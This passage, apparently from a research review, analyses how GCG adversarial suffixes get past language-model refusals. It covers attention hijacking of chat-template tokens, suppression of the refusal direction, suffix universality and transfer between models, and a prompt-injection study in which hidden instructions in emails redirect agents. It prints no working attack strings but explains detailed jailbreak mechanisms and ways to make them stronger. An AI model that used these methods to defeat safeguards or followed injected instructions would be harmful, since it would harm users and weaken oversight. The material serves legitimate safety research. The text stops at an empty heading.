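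The control with random strings is essential because attention weights add up to 1, so any added text can take some attention away from the request. The amount it takes can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose one head at the last template token passes on 10 units of refusal when it attends fully to the request and 0 when it attends fully to the template. Full attention to a random string also gives 0, while full attention to the adversarial suffix gives −2.

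| Added text | Attention to the request | Attention to the added text | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | 7.0 |
| Random string | 63% | 10% | 6.3 |
| Adversarial suffix | 28% | 60% | 1.6 |

In the last row, the request contributes 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 and the suffix subtracts 0.60 × 2 = 1.2. So a suffix can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, adding a contribution against refusal, or both. The first effect is larger in this example but may not be in a real model.

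One suffix on one very small model is limited evidence, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Attention Slipping* (2025) found that over the course of several kinds of attack, attention gradually moved away from the harmful request as the text around it changed. The paper also examined Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, two defenses that alter the user's message. Their effectiveness depended on how much attention they restored to the request, although neither was designed to affect attention.

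But *Attention Slipping* reports the same shift for different jailbreak methods, and it lists both role-play and adversarial suffixes as ways to build a context around a request. The shift therefore can't be what distinguishes gibberish from other jailbreaks. It may be how any added text overcomes a refusal once it attracts enough attention.

### The suffix on a reply that has already agreed

Nothing so far contradicts the forced-opening view. Weakening refusal at the template tokens might matter only because it makes "Sure" more likely than "I cannot", after which the model continues as usual. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. Where Arditi and colleagues had studied a single suffix, they used GCG to make 1,200 for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each optimized for one harmful request. They then tried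 each suffix on 741 requests, for almost 890,000 combinations.

Researchers prefilled the model's reply with agreement and compared the results with and without a suffix. Many suffixes still raised the success rate, which contradicts the strict version of the forced-opening view.

Ben-Tov and colleagues next investigated how the suffix acts. They blocked attention between particular parts of the text, so that information could not pass directly from one part to another. When they stopped the last template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. The words of the reply could still attend to the suffix directly, but evidently this was seldom enough. The paper calls the mechanism shallow because the suffix has its effect right before the reply begins.

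The same block also stopped most of the jailbreaks in which the reply had a prefilled opening. This result is harder to explain by forced openings than the first one, because the prefilled words were the same with or without the block. The suffix's effect on the template tokens, which come before the opening, must therefore still matter after the opening, presumably because the model keeps attending to those tokens as it generates the rest of the reply. Some prefilled jailbreaks survived the block, which is expected because prefilling often works without any suffix.

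A defender of the view could object that the opening should include more than the prefilled words. GCG's target also restates the request, and Struppek and colleagues found that naming the task made prefilling much more effective. If an experimenter prefills only general agreement, the suffix may still help by making the rest of a good opening more likely. The objection is reasonable, and experimenters could test it by prefilling longer and longer openings to see whether the suffix's extra effect disappears. But the longer the opening has to be, the less the view differs from the claim that the suffix makes a harmful reply more likely.

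The result helps explain why GCG succeeded several times as often as prefilling after the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. Unlike a prefilled opening, a suffix that keeps refusal weak would interfere with a model's attempt to recover from a bad start.

### How strongly a suffix dominates the template tokens

To explain why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much each part of the prompt influences the template tokens. Attention weights alone are a poor measure, because a token can receive a lot of attention and pass on very little. They used a dominance score instead. In outline, if $c_j$ is the vector that attention brings from token $j$ to a template token, and $h$ is the state these vectors help to build, the dominance of a part $T$ of the prompt is the dot product

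$$D(T) = \Big\langle \sum_{j \in T} c_j, \; h \Big\rangle$$

A part has high dominance if it contributes a long vector that points the same way as the sum. In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the request contributes (4, 0) and the template (1, 1). Their sum is (5, 1), so the request's dominance is 4 × 5 = 20. Suppose an added suffix contributes (0, 6) and takes so much attention that the request contributes only (1, 0). The sum becomes (2, 7), which gives the suffix a dominance of 6 × 7 = 42 and the request only 1 × 2 = 2.

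Real GCG suffixes showed a milder version of this pattern. They had about 1.5 times the influence of other kinds of suffix, and they also suppressed the influence of the request. The paper calls this hijacking.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that more dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal, meaning that they worked on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality rank. This doesn't show whether one causes the other, since a longer or luckier search might produce suffixes that are both more dominant and more universal.

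Two interventions make that less likely. When the researchers changed the search to favor suffixes that attract the template tokens' attention, universality rose, in some cases fivefold. They also weakened hijacking while the model ran. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a database of attacks on language models, describes the procedure. The contributions that pass from the user's message to the template tokens are ranked by their attention, and the top 1% are shrunk, for example to a tenth of their size. This can be done without identifying which tokens belong to the suffix.

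This damping cut the attack success rate on Gemma-2-2B from 60% to 9%, and left rates of 16% and 24% on two other models. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about two points or less, so the damping didn't work by making the models generally worse at reading their prompts. A jailbreak apparently depends on a few unusually strong contributions that ordinary tasks don't need. The attacks that still succeeded may have spread their influence over more tokens or worked in another way. However, only the tests with prefilled replies can separate a suffix's effect on the opening words from its effect on the rest of the reply. Damping can't, because a weakened suffix would also be less likely to produce "Sure".

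*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers a possible reason why a short string can attract so much attention. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. They are typically punctuation, chat template tokens and the marker at the start of the text. The paper found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are the largest relative changes observed, so the typical effect was presumably smaller. The paper also connects the two strands of evidence, because the sinks changed the model's state along the refusal direction and the suppression built up from layer to layer.

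This may explain why punctuation and part of the chat template kept recurring in optimized strings, and why most of Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish prompts failed without their punctuation. If these tokens attract attention, a suffix may depend on them even though they mean nothing by themselves.

Most of the detailed measurements come from small models. Promptfoo lists the five models that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested. Four have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the fifth is Qwen2.5-32B. All of the suffixes came from GCG or closely related methods, and a different kind of search might find suffixes that work differently.

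*Beyond Suffixes* found that the string's position also affects success rates, which changed substantially when GCG optimized tokens to go before the request, or when the tokens were moved once the search had finished. Text placed before a request can change how the model processes the request, which a suffix can't do. An explanation based on the information that template tokens take from a suffix may therefore need changes to cover optimized strings in general.

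### Suffixes that work on requests they were not tuned for

If a suffix weakens refusal in general, a search aimed at one request should sometimes find a string that works on many. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found exactly this. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, optimized a separate GCG suffix for each, and tried all 50 suffixes on all 50 requests. If $J(q_i, s_j)$ is 1 when suffix $s_j$ succeeds on request $q_i$ and 0 when it fails, they compared three success rates:

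$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i} J(q_i, s_i), \qquad \frac{1}{50^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} J(q_i, s_j), \qquad \max_j \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i} J(q_i, s_j)$$

The first uses each suffix only on its own request, the second averages over every combination of suffix and request, and the third takes the one suffix that does best overall.

The first rate was the lowest, even though it is the only one in which each suffix is tested on the request it was made for. On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, an earlier workshop version of the work, gives 92% for the best suffix on Llama-2.

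Picking the best of 50 suffixes exaggerates the difference, because some will do well by luck and Huang and colleagues chose the winner on the same requests they scored it on. But luck can't explain most of the difference. If every suffix had a true success rate of 40%, and results on different requests were independent, the best of 50 would score about 56% on average, compared with the 88% observed. The average over all combinations, which doesn't depend on picking a winner, was also higher than the rate for suffixes on their own requests.

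Huang and colleagues conclude that the best suffixes switch off refusal directly instead of forcing a particular reply. They also give more mundane reasons, which they partly checked, why GCG finds a universal suffix only occasionally. Fewer than a tenth of the suffixes were strongly universal. GCG rarely gets close to the best possible suffix, and repeating the search from ten random starts gave suffixes of very different universality. Some requests also produced better suffixes than others, even after allowing for this randomness. The loss may also poorly predict success, so optimizing a suffix for one request can work less well on that request than optimizing it for another. These reasons are compatible with the conclusion about refusal because they concern how often the search succeeds, not what a universal suffix does inside the model.

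Universality by itself doesn't refute the forced-opening view, because the targets in AdvBench all begin in much the same way. A suffix that worked only by producing its exact target would be useless on other requests, since each target restates its own request, but one that produced just "Sure, here is" could work on many. Clearer evidence for the switching-off hypothesis comes from a version of GCG that also minimized activity along the refusal direction, which raised success on Llama-3 from 2% to over 50%. This search still rewarded a chosen reply, so the result shows that suppressing refusal helps, but not that ordinary GCG suffixes always suppress it.

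### Harm that the model still registers

When the suffix switches off refusal, the model may no longer recognize the request as harmful, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. The suffix can't change any signal of harm the model computes while reading the request, because the suffix comes later. It is unclear whether that signal still reaches the template tokens.

According to *Minionese*, a 2025 study extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and found that each could be changed without the other. Models could still represent an input as harmful under jailbreaks that suppressed their refusals. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the components responsible in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They collected several kinds of attack, including GCG, role-play-like prompts written by other models, and prompts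 padded with many examples. Of about 10,000 attempts, they kept only those where the model refused the original request and answered the altered one, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Some heads, mostly in early layers, were active on harmful requests but much less active when an attack succeeded. Others, in the middle layers, stayed active or became more active. The researchers traced these contributions back to individual tokens and found that the text added by the attack caused the drop in the early heads. The middle heads responded even more strongly to that text than to the plain request.

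Sorting heads by whether their activity rises or falls tends to produce two groups, so the interventions are more informative than the sorting. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads, with no attack in the prompt, raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to over 95%. Losing those heads is therefore enough to break refusal, though Yin and colleagues point out that real attacks may also work in other ways. Removing the heads in the other group greatly weakened the signal in the middle layers. A detector built on signals that persist under attack recognized harmful prompts about as well as competing methods, without any training.

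This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen 1.8B, where activity along the refusal direction fell to the level of harmless requests. The results may differ because the models differ or because Arditi and colleagues used only one suffix. Yin and colleagues pooled several kinds of attack, so the signal that survives in their data may come more from readable jailbreaks than from gibberish. Some activity may also survive in both cases but fall below the level that triggers a refusal. Analyzing the GCG attacks separately would help, since a pooled average can hide a large drop in one group.

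### Where this leaves the three explanations

The prefilling test on Gemma-2-2B contradicts the strict forced-opening view, at least for openings that only express agreement, but it is consistent with a weaker version. GCG searches for strings that make the opening likely, and suppressing refusal is an effective way to do this because a model that isn't inclined to refuse will usually start by agreeing. On this view, the opening then makes compliance more likely, as it does in prefilling experiments, and the suffix continues to do so after the opening is in place. How much each contributes probably varies between models. The suffix's direct effect should matter more in models trained to recover after a compliant opening.

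On the unfamiliar-text view, the findings suggest that safety training may have failed to cover competition for attention at the template tokens. The request can't be the unfamiliar part, since the model processes it as usual, and the signs of harm that Yin and colleagues detected suggest that the model often still recognizes the harm. Example requests in safety training presumably end soon after the harmful part, so the model had little reason to learn to keep attending to that part when something else attracts attention more strongly. This explanation is more precise than saying that the prompt looks strange, and it is consistent with the failure of random strings, which are just as strange but don't attract enough attention. It also fits the finding that common tokens such as punctuation can act as attention sinks.

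One could test this claim by training a model to refuse harmful requests followed by GCG suffixes and answer harmless requests followed by the same suffixes, then checking where the template tokens attend. If the gap was in the training data, they should attend to the request again, even with suffixes from a new search. The harmless requests are needed because a model trained against GCG suffixes may otherwise learn to treat gibberish itself as a reason to refuse, as the one Vega and colleagues tested apparently did.

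The same measurements also fit the non-robust features view. Activity along the refusal direction resembles the score of a simple classifier, with many heads and tokens each adding a little for or against refusal. A suffix would then be a collection of tokens that count against refusal. Ilyas and colleagues would call these tokens features only if they also help the model classify ordinary prompts, for instance because similar tokens usually accompany harmless requests. The attention results don't show that they do. A token could just as well attract attention through an accident of training, which would make it closer to the quirks that Nakkiran exploited in image classifiers.

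Researchers could check whether the suffix tokens that most reduce activity along the refusal direction occur more often with answered requests than with refused ones in the fine-tuning data. Wallace and colleagues did a similar check for trigger words. Developers seldom publish fine-tuning data, but researchers could use an open model with a public training set.

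## Whether suffixes carry over to other models

Testing a suffix on other models gives some evidence of whether it exploits something that many models have learned or an accident of one model's training, which experiments on a single model can't show. If the suffix also stops a model that the search never used from refusing, the two models probably share a weakness, unless the second one refuses so weakly that almost any added text would work.

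### What each view predicts

On the forced-opening view, a suffix that makes a second model start with "Sure, here is" should often get an answer from it too, because language models generally continue a reply as it began. But the view doesn't explain why a string that produces this opening in one model should produce it in another. It does suggest that suffixes should transfer more often between models that begin their replies in similar ways, and that transfer should often fail on models such as Gemma-2, which tend to agree to a request and then not fulfill it.

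The strong version of the unfamiliar-text view implies that strangeness alone switches off refusal. A suffix from any source should then work on every model whose safety training lacked such text. Random strings fail, which counts against this version. On the weaker version, each model has a few scattered strings that happen to defeat its refusals. There is no particular reason for separately trained models to share these strings, so transfer should be rare unless the models had very similar safety training. Both versions imply that the target model's safety training matters more than its general resemblance to the source model.

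The non-robust features view most clearly predicts that suffixes should transfer more often the more alike two models are. A suffix that exploits one model's quirks, as Nakkiran's images did, should fail on every other model.

These predictions are hard to separate in practice. Two models from the same developer usually share much of their pretraining text, safety data and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so transfer between them fits almost any explanation.

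### The first results, on commercial chatbots

In 2023 Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and added them to requests to commercial chatbots. The best single suffixes succeeded on a third to a half of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as answered if any worked, the rate on PaLM-2 rose to 66%. The rate on Anthropic's Claude was only 2.1%.

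Trying several suffixes on each request can produce an increase like the one on PaLM-2, even if no individual suffix gets better. The best single suffix worked on 36.1% of requests on PaLM-2. If two suffixes each had that success rate and succeeded independently, at least one would work on about 59% of requests. The increase does show that different suffixes succeeded on different requests, so none of them turned off PaLM-2's refusals for every request.

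Zou and colleagues say that suffixes optimized on Vicuna may have done so well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Vicuna would then be a partial copy of its target, and the result would be little evidence that suffixes carry over to unrelated models. Vicuna's training doesn't explain the PaLM-2 result, though, where the best single suffix did slightly better than on GPT-4.

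### A stricter test on open models

Commercial chatbots are hard to study because their developers can add filters or patch a known weakness without announcing it. Meade, Patel and Reddy therefore concentrated on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer*. They tuned three suffixes on each of three source groups that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco.

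They also changed how to count a success. Zou and colleagues had only checked replies for phrases typical of refusals. Meade and colleagues had Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, judge each reply. They then reported the gain from the suffix,

$$\Delta = \max(0,\; A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}})$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the attack success rates with and without it. The subtraction matters because some chatbots hardly need a jailbreak. Koala-7B answered 32% of the AdvBench requests with no suffix at all.

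Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B but not to OpenChat-3.5. The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained these three for safety with preference optimization, a group of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama-2-Chat among the open models that their suffixes affected, so the stricter judge and wider test produced considerably different results.

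Meade and colleagues tuned suffixes on six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, to test whether suffixes that can beat a well-trained model transfer better than those from weaker models. None transferred to either size of Llama-2-Chat unless the search had used that model. Suffixes tuned on the 7B version failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although the two belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer.

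### Failed searches and missing suffixes

These failures could mean that no suffix works on both models, or that such suffixes exist but GCG seldom finds them. Meade and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out such suffixes.

In their own results, the search itself often failed. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes tuned on that model produced an average gain of only four percentage points. Of three suffixes tuned on both sizes of Llama-2 together, two got no harmful answers from either. Suffixes that fail on the models they were tuned on are a poor test of whether working suffixes transfer. Huang and colleagues did find working suffixes for Llama-2. *Checkpoint-GCG* (2025) also supports distinguishing failed searches from failed transfer, because a better-informed search found working strings on models that had seemed to resist ordinary GCG.

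The mean gain of zero came from nine suffixes, too few to rule out fairly frequent transfer. If one GCG suffix in ten transferred to a given model, nine attempts would all miss about 39% of the time. But Meade and colleagues made 63 suffixes in all, from 21 groups of source models, and even the best group's suffixes barely transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a rate of one in ten, nearly 60 independent attempts would all miss less than 1% of the time. So among GCG's results, suffixes that transfer to this model are either absent or much rarer than one in ten.

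### The same base model with different safety training

Another part of the study gives more direct evidence about the cause. Meade and colleagues gave the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B simpler forms of safety training, in which the model only imitates example replies. They trained one version, Saferpaca, on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and another on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat.

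Without a suffix, all three models looked safe. Across five sets of harmful requests, Saferpaca gave harmful replies to 2.1% on average, the imitator of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 0.2%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat itself to none. But GCG broke the imitation-trained models more often and in fewer steps than Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes tuned on other models also transferred readily to Saferpaca but hardly at all to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

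Saferpaca and Llama-2-7B-Chat started from the same pretrained model, so the large difference in transfer must come from what happened after pretraining. This counts against the view that shared pretraining features are enough for a suffix to transfer. Such features could still contribute, because a suffix might push both models in the same direction but overcome only the weaker model's refusal.

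Preference optimization may not be the reason Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted the transferred suffixes. The model also went through far more safety training than a model with 2,000 examples, which could also explain the result. OpenChat resisted the suffixes too, although it had no preference training for safety.

### What distinguishes a suffix that spreads

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will work on requests other than the one it was optimized for. For each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat), they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model.

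Their main measure is the suffix's push away from the refusal direction. If $h(x)$ is the model's activation at the end of request $x$, and $r$ is the refusal direction, the push of suffix $s$ is

$$\text{push}(x, s) = r^\top h(x) - r^\top h(x \oplus s)$$

A large push means the suffix removes much of the activity that would normally produce a refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured how far the suffix moved the activation in all other directions, how strongly the request without the suffix activated the refusal direction, and how similar the new request was to the original one.

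Of the suffix's properties, the push best predicted success. Considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama-3.2 and about 35 on Llama-2, with the other two models in between. The same increase in the similarity of the requests multiplied the odds by at most 1.9, and similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. Movement in other directions helped less consistently, and its effect changed sign between models when all the properties were considered together. On Vicuna, the request's own activity along the refusal direction mattered more than the push.

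Whether a suffix works on a new request therefore doesn't depend much on how closely that request resembles the old one. This agrees with the evidence that good suffixes suppress refusal in general. But the push is measured in the attacked model shortly before it replies, when a model that is about to comply will usually have little refusal activity. The measurement helps explain how a suffix succeeds, but it doesn't explain why a suffix tuned on one model would produce a push in another.

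Only one part of the study concerns transfer between models, and it covers only Llama-3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama-3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. From Llama-3.2 to Qwen, a larger push was again associated with more success. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find a reliable pattern.

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. Qwen may be easier to attack, which fits the results within each model, where suffixes transfer most widely on Qwen and least on Llama-3.2. Alternatively, a search against a more resistant model may have to find stronger suffixes. Comparing Llama's suffixes with Qwen's own, all on Qwen, would help to separate these explanations, since only the second predicts that Llama's would do better than expected for suffixes optimized on another model.

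### Models that represent text alike

If suffixes exploit patterns that models share, they should transfer better between more similar models. Angell and colleagues tested this for jailbreaks in general, using all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

They needed a way to compare models whose activations have different lengths and meanings. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all such neighbor pairs in two models, their similarity is

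$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

For example, with four neighbors per prompt, one model might place a question about teapots nearest to prompts A, B, C and D, and another might place it nearest to C, D, E and F. Two of the six distinct neighbors appear in both lists, so the similarity for the teapot question is 0.33. The prompts are harmless so that the measure doesn't just reflect whether the two models refuse the same things.

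The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests. Every model answered each jailbreak ten times, and a judge model scored how harmful and helpful the replies were. Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one model (the source) predicted whether it would succeed at least once on another (the target). Their measure is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target scored higher on the source than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

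No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so high similarity seems to be sufficient for strong transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This is weaker evidence for the features view than it may appear. The measure compares how jailbreaks rank by success, not how often they succeed, so a model that is rarely jailbroken can still score well. The collection also includes role-play, translations into rare languages and encoded text, and differences between these methods could account for much of the result without involving gibberish suffixes. For example, two capable models can both decode a cipher that a small model can't, and the same abilities may make their representations more alike.

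### Making two models more alike

The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues is better evidence because it deliberately changes how similar two models are. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the replies of another, the teacher. Angell and colleagues used three pairs from different families and had each teacher answer 52,000 harmless instructions. The student also trained on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

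Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs. For a Qwen student and a Gemma teacher, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, whose training had not changed. The student had learned nothing about the teacher's refusals, so shared safety data can't explain the increase.

This first test used the same mixed collection of jailbreaks, but Angell and colleagues also tested suffixes. They ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, then tried the resulting suffixes on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled student transferred better in every comparison they report. The caveat about Vicuna involves an accidental version of the same experiment, with ChatGPT as the teacher.

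It's less clear that similar internal representations caused the improvement. Distillation also teaches the student to write like the teacher, including how to begin a reply. In the suffix test, GCG's target was a compliant answer the student itself gave once its refusal direction was removed, rather than the usual "Sure, here is". After distillation, that answer would sound more like the teacher. The suffix would then aim at an opening more natural for the teacher, which is what matters under the forced-opening view. AdvPrefix found a large effect of this kind on Llama-3 when it replaced the standard opening with better ones.

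Running GCG on both versions of the student with the same fixed target would remove this difference. If the distilled student's suffixes still transferred better, that would support the features view.

### Similarity within and across families

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured transfer among 20 open models, using only GCG suffixes. They also compared how similarly the models arrange a set of harmful prompts in their internal representations. Greater similarity went with more transfer within model families (rank correlation +0.91) but with less transfer across families (−0.34).

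The first correlation leaves out Hermes-2, a model from the Mistral family. Its suffixes work well on the other Mistral-family models, but theirs work poorly on it. Including Hermes-2 gives a correlation of +0.78. The correlation also pools 26 pairs from three families, 15 of them from the Mistral family. In the results for individual pairs, all 15 had more transfer than any pair from the other two families. They also seem to be the most similar pairs. If they are, the difference between families alone would produce a correlation of about +0.73, even if similarity had no effect within any family.

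Part of the full set of results, for suffixes that GCG tuned to one request at a time, suggests why the two correlations disagree:

| Model that GCG attacked | Success on NeuralChat | Success on Zephyr | Success on Qwen | Success on Llama-2 | Success on Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 72% | 67% | 8% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama-3 | 73% | 50% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral | 72% | 56% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
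| Qwen | 69% | 67% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| Zephyr | 70% | 65% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Whether a suffix transfers depends far more on the target model than on the source. Suffixes from every source worked on NeuralChat, while almost none worked on Llama-3. Llama-2 and Qwen represent harmful prompts quite similarly, scoring 76% on another of the paper's measures, but their suffixes rarely worked on each other. Llama-2 and NeuralChat score only 9%, yet Llama-2's suffixes broke NeuralChat 72% of the time. A few weak targets like NeuralChat are enough to make the correlation across families negative.

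Some of this success may not be transfer. Suffixes from Llama-3 worked on Llama-3 itself only 1% of the time, so they are unlikely to be powerful jailbreaks for NeuralChat. More likely, NeuralChat answers many harmful requests without a suffix, or complies when almost any text is added. Unlike Meade and colleagues, Wertheizer and colleagues don't subtract the success rate without a suffix, so their figures for weak targets are hard to interpret.

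The more informative targets are models that resist most suffixes except those tuned on them. Qwen answered 54% of requests with suffixes tuned on it, but no more than 12% with suffixes from any other model. For Yi-6B the figures were 67% and 28%, and for Llama-2 they were 23% and 1%. Most of what made a suffix work on these models seems to have been specific to the model, which is closer to Nakkiran's quirks than to features that many models share. However, each suffix was also specific to one request, and suffixes tuned on several models at once might carry over better.

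### Poorly optimized suffixes and the attempt to block transfer

One result in *AnchorRep* appears to show that suffixes with a high final loss work better on new requests. Wertheizer and colleagues tried 15 suffixes on 29 requests that the search had not used, all on Mistral-7B. Those with a high final loss succeeded 71.3% of the time, and the rest 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a long search fits the suffix too closely to its original request, while a poorer search finds a broader weakness.

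The evidence is thin. The two rates and the overall rate of 51.3% imply that the high-loss group had only three suffixes, and one of them succeeded on 93.1% of the requests. The same paper's discussion calls the rates for weakly optimized and high-loss suffixes "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point gap. In another test on Mistral-7B, suffixes from a search that had barely begun succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 36% after a full search. Without results for random strings and for requests with no suffix, it isn't clear how much of that 30% the suffixes caused.

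The idea is still plausible because the loss predicts success poorly. Lowering the loss further could make a suffix less general if doing so fits the suffix to details that matter only for one request or one model.

*AnchorRep* is a defense that tries to remove this similarity by training a model to move its representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model, the anchor. Additional training terms preserve refusals and ordinary behavior. On Mistral-7B, the defense reduced the success rate of transferred suffixes from about 36% to about 1%. Wertheizer and colleagues take this as evidence that shared representations let attacks transfer between models.

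Their own control weakens that conclusion. When they removed the term that pushes the representations apart and kept the others, no transferred suffixes succeeded. They keep the term because the model refused harmless requests much more often without it, but strengthening refusal was evidently enough to stop transfer.

### Commercial models in 2026

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer to much more recent commercial models, but they used prompt injection, a different kind of attack. The attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email or a calendar entry, that an AI agent reads while doing a job for someone else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. Here GCG optimized strings placed both before and after the instruction, not only a suffix.

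They tuned the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and selected cases that had worked on it at least some of the time. They then used the same strings on seven other models. Some strings came from a search on one task, and others from a search on many tasks at once:

| Model | Success with strings for one task | Success with strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
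| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The suffixes still worked on Qwen models nearly sixty times larger but mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family, with Gemini 2.5 Flash a partial exception. All of these models are from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors. The success rates outside the family are very different from the 2023 rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

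The result within the Qwen family is also harder to interpret than it looks in the table. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction worked without optimized strings in roughly a quarter of the messaging tasks and a fifth of the banking tasks. If the larger Qwen models are similarly ready to follow instructions in the material they read, part of the 22–36% success rate doesn't come from the strings. A low rate on GPT-5 is ambiguous too, because even readable injections that another model wrote and refined against GPT-5 itself succeeded less than 5% of the time. The strings may have failed because GPT-5 is hard to attack by any method.

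The larger limitation for this question is that many of these instructions ask for ordinary actions, such as sending an email. The agent should ignore them because they come from the wrong source, not because answering would be harmful. Hofer and colleagues therefore show that GCG strings can be specific to a model family, but they don't measure how well a suffix that stops one model from refusing harmful requests works on another.

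### Shared features, shared data or shared weaknesses

The most consistent result across these studies is that transfer depends on how well the target model refuses. Suffixes transferred easily to models with light safety training and rarely to models with thorough safety training, even when the source and target were closely related. This favors explanations that involve weaknesses in safety training, but not necessarily the explanation that safety training fails on unfamiliar text. A model whose refusals are easily disrupted would be vulnerable whether the suffix forced an opening, distracted the model or exploited a non-robust feature.

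Shared features probably contribute as well. Distillation increased transfer even though the student never saw the teacher's refusals, and the 2023 suffixes also transferred to PaLM-2, which the caveat about Vicuna doesn't explain. But if shared features were the main cause of transfer, suffixes that worked well on Qwen or Yi should have worked on more of the other models tested. The features view is most plausible in a limited form, in which a suffix contains some patterns that other models share and some that only its source model has. The shared patterns would then be enough to overcome a weak refusal, but overcoming a strong one would require the whole suffix.

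Shared training data could help suffixes transfer through several mechanisms, since similar data can give two models the same useful features, the same accidental correlations or the same gaps in safety training. Only shared useful features would support the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. A shared tokenizer might also help, since a different tokenizer can split the same suffix into different tokens. It can't be the whole explanation, because suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama-2 that share a tokenizer.

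A better experiment would vary pretraining and safety training separately. Researchers could pretrain two models with the same design and tokenizer on different text, then apply the same two courses of safety training to separate copies of each, producing four chatbots. They would tune suffixes on one chatbot and measure how much those suffixes raise the attack success rate on the other three, compared with using no suffix. The suffixes should transfer best to the chatbot that shares only the first one's pretraining if the attack relies on features learned in pretraining, and to the one that shares only its safety training if the attack relies on gaps in that training.

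The comparison between Saferpaca and Llama-2-7B-Chat comes closest to covering half of this design. It held pretraining fixed and changed the safety training, and transfer went from common to almost absent. Nobody yet knows how much transfer would remain between models with the same safety training but different pretraining.

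## Whether the suffix has to be gibberish

Adversarial suffixes may look like gibberish only because of how GCG searches. Its loss doesn't reward readable text, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, so the search will nearly always end at an unreadable string. If readable suffixes can work just as well, strange tokens aren't necessary. That would contradict the simple form of the unfamiliar-text view, in which strangeness alone stops the model from refusing. It would also count against the non-robust features view, if those features have to look like noise to people. The forced-opening view is compatible with either result, since any text that produces the opening would work.

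### Readable fragments in GCG suffixes

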